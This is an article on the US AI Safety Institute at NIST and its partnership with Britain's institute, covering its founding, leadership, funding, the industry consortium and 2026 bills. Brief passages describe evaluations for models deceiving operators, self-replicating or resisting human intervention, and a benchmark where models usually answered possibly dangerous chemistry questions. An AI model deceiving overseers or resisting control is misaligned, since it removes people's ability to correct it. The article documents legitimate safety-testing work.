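# The US AI Safety Institute at NIST and the 2024 US–UK Partnership Agreement

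## Two governments and frontier AI in 2023

The US AI Safety Institute was an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its job was to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and to write guidance on testing them. Like NIST, it did not regulate. The Biden administration announced the institute on 1 November 2023, six days after Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a British AI Safety Institute. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced models together.

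Both institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, and both have been renamed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and says it is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and by autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

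### What there was to test, and who could test it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain's Government Office for Science, GO-Science (2023), noted that in October 2023 the term mostly meant huge neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluation systematically assesses what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, such as whether it would give real help to someone making a chemical weapon. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. In red-teaming, people test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Under the American legal definition, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), red teams often work in a controlled environment and alongside the developer.

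In 2023 most frontier AI safety work happened inside the companies that built the models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government objected that nobody outside could verify the results and that companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality. Tests bearing on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that governments hold and companies do not. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, warned in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that such tests could have legal ramifications for private firms. Ministers would also struggle to write good rules for the technology if their own officials did not understand it.

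Officials were poorly equipped to fill the gap. Donelan's department had roughly 1,500 civil servants. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government unit, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and he had paused his PhD to take the job.

### From GPT-4 to the autumn

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT had become a sensation a few months earlier, and Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* described the race it had started, in which Google and the Chinese company Baidu were preparing chatbots and Microsoft had just added one to its search engine. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI, at its own discretion, gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to look for power-seeking behaviour. The LessWrong post *GPT-4* reproduces the passage from OpenAI's safety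 document that records ARC's access.

Also that spring, hundreds of AI experts signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak quoted it in October, but also told his audience that some experts thought AI would never cause human extinction.

In March, the British government had announced a taskforce on foundation models, though it was not at first a testing body. Foundation models are systems trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks, and frontier models are the most advanced of them. On 24 April the government added £100 million. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, focused mainly on industrial aims: "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption across the economy, and purchases for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It treated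 safety largely as a way to make the public and businesses trust the technology enough to use it. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and likewise reported directly to the top of government, in its case to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

Over the summer, the taskforce's emphasis shifted toward safety. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as chair. It made safety research a key focus for the months before a global AI safety summit that Britain would host later in the year. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reported that AI companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a change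 that Hogarth's first progress report attributed to the risks at the frontier of AI.

That report is a good record of how a government acquires expertise quickly. In eleven weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce grew from the lone researcher to a team with more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. This is a generous measure, since ten people with five years each would reach it. The Taskforce's advisers included deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, ARC co-founder Paul Christiano, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. One of its partners was ARC Evals, which had already examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the capacity to copy themselves and keep running without human help. By 30 October, the Taskforce had 150 years of combined experience and 11 partner organisations, according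 to Hogarth (2023).

During the same months, the US government obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. In May the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on 21 July it announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), bringing the total to 15.

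The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The one closest to the later work of the institutes concerns red-teaming, by the companies' own staff and by outsiders. It lists what the testers should look at:

- whether a model lowers the barriers to developing or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps to find or exploit software vulnerabilities
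- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether it can make copies of itself
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society

Companies also promised to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of major new models, to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound. They agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

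Where the eight commitments referred to particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. They provided for outside testing by independent experts but did not promise any government agency access to unreleased models. The British taskforce had obtained a pledge of such access a month earlier. The US government therefore had a list of things worth testing for, but no American public body had been promised the chance to do the testing.

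The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap. In its fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it disclosed that an executive order was already in preparation. It also named 20 governments, including Britain's, that it had consulted about the commitments, and expressed support for the coming British summit. The two governments had therefore been talking about AI safety since at least July.

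### The taskforce becomes an institute

Sunak announced the UK institute on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He pointed out that only the developers were testing their models, while competing to build the best ones quickest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He rejected early legislation on principle, as a threat to innovation, and because nobody can write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The government would first build the capability to understand the models. He said Britain could now set up "the world's first AI Safety Institute" because the taskforce's £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, and because the companies had given Britain privileged access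 to their models.

Sunak also said in the speech that he wanted partner countries to work together to make sure AI systems were safe before release, and he offered the institute's work to the world. He was open about an economic motive, saying that leadership in safe AI would draw jobs and investment to Britain.

On the same day, the office of US Vice President Kamala Harris announced her trip to the summit. In *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, Allen (2023) promised a major policy speech in London on 1 November but did not mention an American institute. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many tasks on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, issued that day, put NIST in charge of the government's technical work on AI safety, including test environments for frontier models.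 It did not mention an institute either.

Two days later, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the US Embassy in London, on the day the summit opened at Bletchley Park (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

On the summit's first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It places a strong responsibility for safety on developers, including through testing. It lists "relevant public sector capability" among the policies that countries might pursue, but does not call for the founding of an institute. It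 also allows that national approaches may differ.

Ten countries and the European Union, without China, went further at a smaller meeting with ten AI developers on 2 November, where they agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), recorded that governments planned to invest in their own testing capability and to share results where they safely could. Under the statement, each government would see to outside evaluation of the frontier models developed within its borders. Most of the companies at the meeting were American, so much of this work would fall to the United States.

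Britain launched its institute the same day. The policy paper that ministers laid before Parliament turned the taskforce into the institute "as of today", with Hogarth still as chair and the taskforce's researchers as the first staff. Donelan's department kept the other duties, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national capability, which had been the taskforce's main purposes in April. The institute inherited the summer's safety work, and the paper defined its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

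The UK government gave it three functions to begin with. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Early evaluations would cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could serve criminals or weapon-makers as well as legitimate users, such as skill in chemistry or hacking
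- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions, some of which would show up only after release
- the strength of safeguards, which testers would probe by attacking both whole systems and single components
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate itself or resist human attempts to intervene

According to the paper, such tests might miss the limits of a model's capabilities, so the institute would not certify any system as safe. It was not a regulator and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models was also less secure than Sunak's speech suggested, because the companies had made their pledge to the taskforce, and the paper said only that the government "will seek" the same for the institute. Its funding looked more secure, since it would receive the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding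 each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for models released in 2024.

### Six days apart

The executive order is an obvious explanation for the creation of the US institute. It gave the Commerce Department new duties, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), issued on 1 November, said that the institute would support them. The order cannot explain the creation of the UK institute, because it directed American agencies and Biden signed it four days after Sunak's speech. The UK institute also grew out of a taskforce that dated from the spring.

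Britain announced its institute before the United States did, but the Americans were not necessarily following the British. The US executive order had been in preparation since July at the latest, and the two sides were plainly in touch by the time of the summit. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) named Britain's "planned" institute as a future partner on the day it announced the American one. A day later, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* reported that the two governments had already agreed to a partnership. Neither announcement indicates whether Washington had decided to have an institute before Sunak spoke.

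## The US institute and its place inside NIST

The US institute could test a model and publish advice about it, but it could not keep the model off the market, grant licences or impose fines. Companies that gave it their models did so voluntarily. The White House also expected it to write technical guidance for agencies considering rules or enforcement on watermarks for AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

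The Biden administration set up the institute inside NIST without an act of Congress, which would have fixed its duties and which only Congress could have repealed. The institute therefore depended on NIST's general powers and on the Commerce Department's continued support. NIST's powers did extend to AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, added a section on AI to federal law on NIST, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online edition of the statutes. Under that section, NIST supports voluntary standards for AI and a framework for managing its risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023, ten months before the institute was announced.

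The institute also differed from NIST's laboratories, where scientists work on measurement. It was supposed to do some fundamental research, but mainly to help it test particular commercial products, often on the developers' timetable. In its budget request for 2025, NIST asked for $40.1 million for the institute and, separately, $9.9 million for the laboratories' work on the science behind AI testing.

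### What the executive order asked for

Most of the institute's early work came from Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order divides the work on AI safety among several departments, and most of its deadlines run from the day of signing.

| Who was responsible | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary, acting through NIST | Guidelines for safe development of AI, benchmarks for evaluating it, guidelines for red-teaming, and test environments | 26 July 2024 |
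| Energy secretary | A plan for tools and test environments to detect nuclear, chemical, biological and similar threats from AI | 26 July 2024 |
| Commerce secretary | Compulsory reports from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters | 28 January 2024 |
| Commerce secretary | Draft rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models | 28 January 2024 |
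| Homeland Security secretary | An advisory board on AI safety and security | None given |

Many of these duties concern "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for something close to a frontier model. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and is useful for many tasks. It also performs very well, or would after slight modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or escaping human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

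NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content, and a companion to its guidance on writing secure software. It had to start work on benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, with a focus on harmful capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and write guidelines for developers red-teaming their own models. It also had to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make test environments available.

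None of these tasks required NIST to test a company's model itself. The order's opening principles call for standardised evaluations of AI systems before use, but its instructions to NIST are to help others carry them out. Two days after the order, the White House's fact sheet on the institute listed "conducting evaluations including red-teaming" among its functions. In-house testing, the core of the British institute's work, therefore entered the American plan with the US institute.

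Biden gave the compulsory part of the order to the Commerce secretary rather than NIST. Using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, he told the secretary to require continuing reports from developers of dual-use foundation models. Companies would have to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models had performed in red-teaming. Until the secretary set other criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold for models in about twelve days.

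Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidelines, companies would have to report the results of tests based on them. Until then, they would report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Commerce Department could find out what companies had learned about their own models, but it did not gain the right to examine the models.

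The provisions that assign this work do not mention an AI safety institute, although the order directed the Homeland Security secretary to establish another new body by name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The order explains why NIST needed more people and money for AI, but NIST could have done the listed tasks with an enlarged programme. Somebody in the administration therefore made a separate decision, by 1 November at the latest, to have an institute and to give it nearly the same name as Britain's.

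### From announcement to working institute

Vice President Harris announced the institute in a speech at the US Embassy in London, according to the official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023). In the transcript, she says she will join Sunak's summit "tomorrow". Press reports are inconsistent about the location. A photo caption in the Reuters article describes a press conference on the first day of the summit, and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, placed the summit in London, although it was at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles away.

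Harris's speech defined AI safety more broadly than Sunak had in October. She mentioned AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, but then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, including bias, fake images and disinformation. The institute's first list of duties reflected this, covering watermarking and discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

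On 1 November 2023, when the institute was announced, Harris told her audience that she and Biden "have established" it, the White House wrote that the administration "is establishing" it, and the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the department "will establish" it. The Commerce Department's tense was the right one. Three months later, on 7 February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* still described an institute "which will be established" at NIST, although the same notice also said that the institute "was established" there. There seems to be no single day on which the institute came into being.

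In the February notice, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser to President Biden, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as its chief technology officer. Kelly said her first priority would be the tasks in the executive order. By then, 100 of the order's 270 days had passed.

On 16 April Raimondo added five more people, listed in the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). Paul Christiano became head of AI safety and Mark Latonero head of international work. Mara Quintero Campbell became chief of staff and acting head of operations, Adam Russell chief vision officer, and Rob Reich a senior adviser. Christiano had already advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, so the two institutes had at least one expert in common from the start.

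NIST was working on the order before the institute had a director. On 19 December 2023 it asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating and red-teaming AI models. The institute published a vision paper, covering its philosophy, mission and goals, on 21 May 2024. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, asked why it had taken so long. In written answers to the committee, NIST (2024) replied that Kelly had needed the three months since her appointment to build a team and consult outsiders. NIST still described testing models before release as something the institute "will pilot". The testing depended on agreements with companies, which came only in the second half of the year.

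On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of models before and after their release. It required the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell three months into the next presidency. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber and nuclear risks to the National Security Agency and the Energy Department.

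### Up to ten million dollars

The institute began with little money compared with the British taskforce, which had started with £100 million. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set up the institute, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*.

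For fiscal year 2025, NIST asked Congress for $50 million for AI, an increase of $41.7 million, which implies that it already had about $8.3 million. When Lucas asked it to justify the figure, NIST answered that other governments and private companies were spending billions on ever more advanced models, and that the United States needed people and tools to keep up. The extra money would turn the testing pilot into "a reliable apparatus" and pay for new methods of testing models' abilities in hacking, the use of software tools, and chemical, biological and nuclear development.

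NIST made this request in a year when Congress was cutting its budget. Excluding projects that Congress had earmarked for others, NIST's research account fell by $33 million in 2024. The agency planned to take $12.3 million of that out of grants and similar awards, and it cancelled the tenth and last year of funding for a forensic science centre led by Iowa State University. The National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that security teams worldwide rely on, had also developed a backlog of thousands of entries. To clear it, NIST made available up to $8.5 million a year, about as much as the United States was spending on the new institute. It did this partly by cutting back its other cybersecurity work.

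NIST's buildings were also in bad shape. The agency had a maintenance backlog of more than $1.1 billion, and it had stopped offering some radiation calibration services because the facility had deteriorated. Lucas cited a National Academies report that put the cost of repairs and modernisation at $5 billion or more over twelve years, and warned that entire laboratory buildings could fail. This affected the institute mostly indirectly, because testing a language model takes skilled staff and computers, not precise control of temperature or vibration. But the institute had to compete for money with roofs, power plants and safety rails, and NIST could not afford them all.

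### The argument for NIST

Between them, officials and industry groups have made roughly the following argument for housing the institute in NIST. Finding out what a model can do is a measurement problem, and NIST is the government's measurement agency. The companies that own the models are more willing to deal with an agency that cannot punish them. The administration could also put an office in NIST immediately, without waiting for Congress.

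Raimondo said in November 2023 that the institute would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". The agency had experience with AI, having just published its risk framework. Its method is to define a quantity, find a repeatable way to measure it, and get others to measure it the same way. AI safety needed such a method in 2023 because each company ran its own tests.

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST that research on testing AI was at an early stage. According to a Wired story reposted by AIPressRoom, they pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts over how to measure, or even define, safety problems. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told VentureBeat that NIST's research had always been methodical and well grounded, but that evaluating "hypothetical risks from general purpose models"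 was uncharted territory.

This objection weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. NIST specializes in turning vague quantities into repeatable tests, so it was a reasonable choice for this task. But such work is slow, and NIST had nine months. The people who had tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities were mostly at the companies and at small non-profits such as ARC. NIST would have to hire them or pay them as partners, and it soon had difficulty doing either.

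Some evidence supports the premise about industry, though most of it comes from interested parties. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, endorsed a bill on the institute's successor when two senators reintroduced it in 2026. The group's statement, in Senator Todd Young's office's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop guidance and benchmarks for AI and its international influence "unmatched", but also complained that NIST lacked resources. NIST similarly told the House committee that biotechnology companies "recognize and trust" its measurements as unbiased.

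Companies trust NIST partly because it cannot force them to do anything, but this also means they can decline a test, offer a weaker version of a model, or allow too little time for testing. The reports required by the order did not solve this problem. They would have given the government the results of companies' assessments of their own models, which Sunak called marking their own homework, whereas the institute was supposed to assess the models independently.

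Still, moving the institute elsewhere would not have given it a right of access. The Energy Department has more classified knowledge and far better computers, but the order did not let it demand models from companies either. Britain also relied on companies' pledges. The lack of compulsory power is a strong objection to voluntary testing, but a weaker one to placing the institute at NIST.

### Outside partners and the appointment of Christiano

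An open scientific agency publishes its methods, awards research money by competition, and expects other scientists to check its results. Some security testing cannot work this way, because a detailed public account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous, and few people are qualified to run the test. Two disputes in the institute's first months grew out of this conflict between openness and security, or at least out of the small pool of qualified experts.

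The House Science Committee's letter of 14 December 2023, from a bipartisan group led by Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, started one of them. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members praised NIST's work on AI but worried that the institute might pay outside organisations whose research was not transparent. NIST had not announced a competition for the grants it was planning. The members expected recipients of federal money for AI safety research to meet the same standards of scientific quality as other federally funded researchers.

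The organisation they had in mind was apparently RAND, a large think tank. Politico's story, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, raised the question of whether NIST staff had told the committee's aides on 2 November, the day after Harris's speech, that the agency intended to work with RAND on AI safety. A NIST spokesperson would not comment on that, but said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. Another spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that NIST had received the letter and would reply through the appropriate channels. NIST publicly asked for advice on testing five days after the letter, but Wired could not establish whether the letter had prompted the request.

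The members had a fair point about procedure. If the briefing took place as described, NIST had a partner in mind one day after the announcement, before the institute had a director, a budget or a published plan. But NIST had 270 days under the order, and an open competition for research grants can easily take most of that time.

The other dispute was about Christiano's appointment. In March 2024, before it was public, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. Christiano has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should be a priority. Many people in these circles worry about future AI catastrophes, and critics accuse them of neglecting present harms such as bias and misinformation. According to VentureBeat, the employees feared that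 his ties would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also objected to how he was hired. The order had supposedly come straight from Raimondo, and one source alleged that the department had rushed him through the process without the staff's knowledge.

VentureBeat based this on at least two unnamed sources. It asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but published before any of them replied. Its headline called the affair a revolt. Two anonymous sources are enough to show that some people at NIST were angry, but not how many, and VentureBeat reported only threats to resign.

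Kaushik defended the appointment, telling VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the order had asked NIST to address. The order's deadlines also required fast hiring, and he thought people should celebrate if the institute managed it. But he sympathised with the scientists, and said that if the appointment drove away some of NIST's best people, Raimondo should weigh what she would lose and reconsider.

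Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April. The official notice, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, presented Christiano as a scientist with a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. At OpenAI he had run the language model alignment team and done pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also launched a leading effort to test frontier models independently. The department defended its choice of leaders in general terms, saying that the institute needed the country's "top talent" and that the new leaders were "the best in their fields", according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

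The department had the stronger argument on qualifications, because hardly anyone else had organised tests of the kind the institute was meant to run, but that does not answer the worry about objectivity. A person's expectations about AI influence which dangers they look for first, and an institute with a few million dollars cannot look for all of them. Harris had promised attention to the full spectrum of risk, and the staff who objected may have doubted that the promise would be kept. The usual protection against such bias is to publish methods and results so that others can criticise them, which is harder to do with security tests than with most of NIST's work.

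### Speed, and the missing statute

The administration saved time by not going to Congress. Harris could announce the institute on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, and NIST could begin with the staff, offices and legal powers it already had. The gain was reduced because the institute had no director for its first 14 weeks, but a bill would almost certainly have taken longer. In the summer of 2026, members of Congress were still trying to pass one for the institute's successor, CAISI.

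Because the office has no statute, a Commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it, and it has no authorised level of funding to cite when money is short. Harris said in her London speech that the executive and Congress should work together on AI laws. By 2026, establishing the office in law had support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort in the House. According to MeriTalk, his plan builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force that he helped lead in the previous Congress.

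At least four proposals circulated that year. In February, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced a Senate bill that would authorise CAISI within NIST to promote voluntary standards and set up test environments with the national laboratories (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). A broader bill would also establish the centre in NIST (BillTrack50, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 27 April, and it went to committee the same day.

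In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to FedScoop, it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre had. The Commerce secretary would appoint the director. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines, study national security risks and monitor foreign competitors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also override many state laws on AI for three years, so members who wanted a permanent testing centre would also have to accept a much more divisive measure.

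Obernolte therefore also had a bill that deals only with the centre, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figures, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the funding level later.

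At the end of June the bill was waiting for a vote of the full House. If it passes, the section authorising the centre would expire five years after enactment, according to PRIA, a service that analyses bills for their effects on household finances. The standards would remain voluntary, so the centre would not become a regulator. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. It gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same ceiling Schumer had announced for the institute two years earlier.

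## The industry consortium

NIST planned from the start to share the institute's work with outsiders. Raimondo (2023) said in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* that NIST was launching a consortium with partners in universities, industry and non-profits.

Legally, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium was a set of research agreements, one between NIST and each member. US law provides a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation, called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

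### How organisations joined

NIST began recruiting members on 2 November 2023 with a notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Any organisation with relevant expertise, products, data or models could send a letter of interest describing the role it wanted and what it would contribute. The notice set no closing date, but in a press release issued the same day, NIST (2023) asked for letters by 2 December and announced a workshop for possible members on 17 November. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), the agency had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024 and then stopped accepting new ones.

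NIST said it would select participants from complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis, which favoured organisations with staff who could answer a government notice quickly. Each successful applicant then signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Organisations that could not legally sign one could join under a different agreement if NIST allowed it.

Members contributed in kind. The notice lists 17 areas of expertise they could offer, from red-teaming and AI fairness to psychometrics and economic analysis. They could also supply models, data or products, provide infrastructure for projects, or host researchers and workshops. In return, they worked with NIST's scientists on shared projects, had a forum for exchanging information, and had a chance to influence methods of testing AI while NIST was still developing them.

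Consortium members did not receive money. The statute behind their agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, lets a federal laboratory offer its partners staff, facilities and equipment, but not funds. About two hundred unpaid partners were valuable to an institute with at most $10 million. They included RAND, the think tank apparently at the centre of the House Science Committee's complaint about grants.

### Who the members were

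Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, the day after she named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director. The first membership list, published by NIST (2024), has 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. A little over half of the members were companies, about three in ten were non-profits and associations, and about one in six were universities. The three government members were the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid and the technology departments of California and Kansas.

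OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the consortium, as did banks, drug companies, accountants and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. The non-profits included groups concerned with catastrophic risks, such as the Center for AI Safety, and others concerned with privacy, labour or civil rights, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. Several member associations represent business, including the Bank Policy Institute and the National Retail Federation, so counting only companies understates industry's share of the membership.

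By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members.

### What they worked on

The notice gave the consortium nine tasks. Most followed the executive order's instructions to NIST, such as guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, red-teaming and authenticating digital content. Others were broader, including the skills AI workers need and how people make sense of AI.

During 2024, members worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. They met in person for the first time that December, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three results that members presented there:

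- findings on a template with which organisations could voluntarily report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ways to improve tests of whether a model would help someone misuse chemistry or biology, covering the model's abilities, the likely threats and the design of the tests
- an assessment of how to protect models that companies offer as an online service from deliberate misuse

The template was for use with NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the companion to its risk framework. The profile is the only NIST publication named in the account of the meeting. The other work consisted of research findings and proposed next steps. NIST did not say which members did this work or how much of it went into official guidance.

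The public record of the consortium's work is poor. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, published in May 2026, reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it was unclear what the group had been doing. FedScoop overlooked the summary of the December meeting, but that is only a page of highlights, which is little documentation for a consortium of nearly 300 organisations.

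### What membership did not mean

American law did not require AI developers to have a licence, and consortium membership did not serve as one. A company that stayed out of the consortium could build and sell the same models as a company that joined.

NIST did not endorse consortium members' products. Under the standard agreement at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, NIST does not evaluate commercial products and will not endorse them. The consortium's current agreement has nearly the same wording. But members had an obvious reason to advertise that they had joined. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the head of the security firm stackArmor said the company was "honored to participate" and stressed the importance of offering "proven solutions" to the government. A customer could easily have taken this to mean that NIST had checked the firm's products.

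Consortium members did not have to hand over models for testing, and many, such as the New York Public Library, had no frontier models. Testing was probably still the most common source of confusion about the consortium. The full headline of VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* described more than 200 leading firms as set to "test and evaluate models", and NIST encouraged this reading when it called the consortium "the largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date".

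Testing a particular company's model required a separate agreement, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic later signed with the institute. Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST research programme that tests models submitted by outsiders, also requires a separate agreement. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* rules out using those tests for oversight or certification.

Consortium members could need a further contract with the institute even to build a test together. Scale AI, which makes tests for AI models, had been a member since the launch but signed its own two-party CRADA with the institute in February 2025. The first product came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have either harmless or harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models,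 which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. When the models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it anyway. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

### New wording, new name

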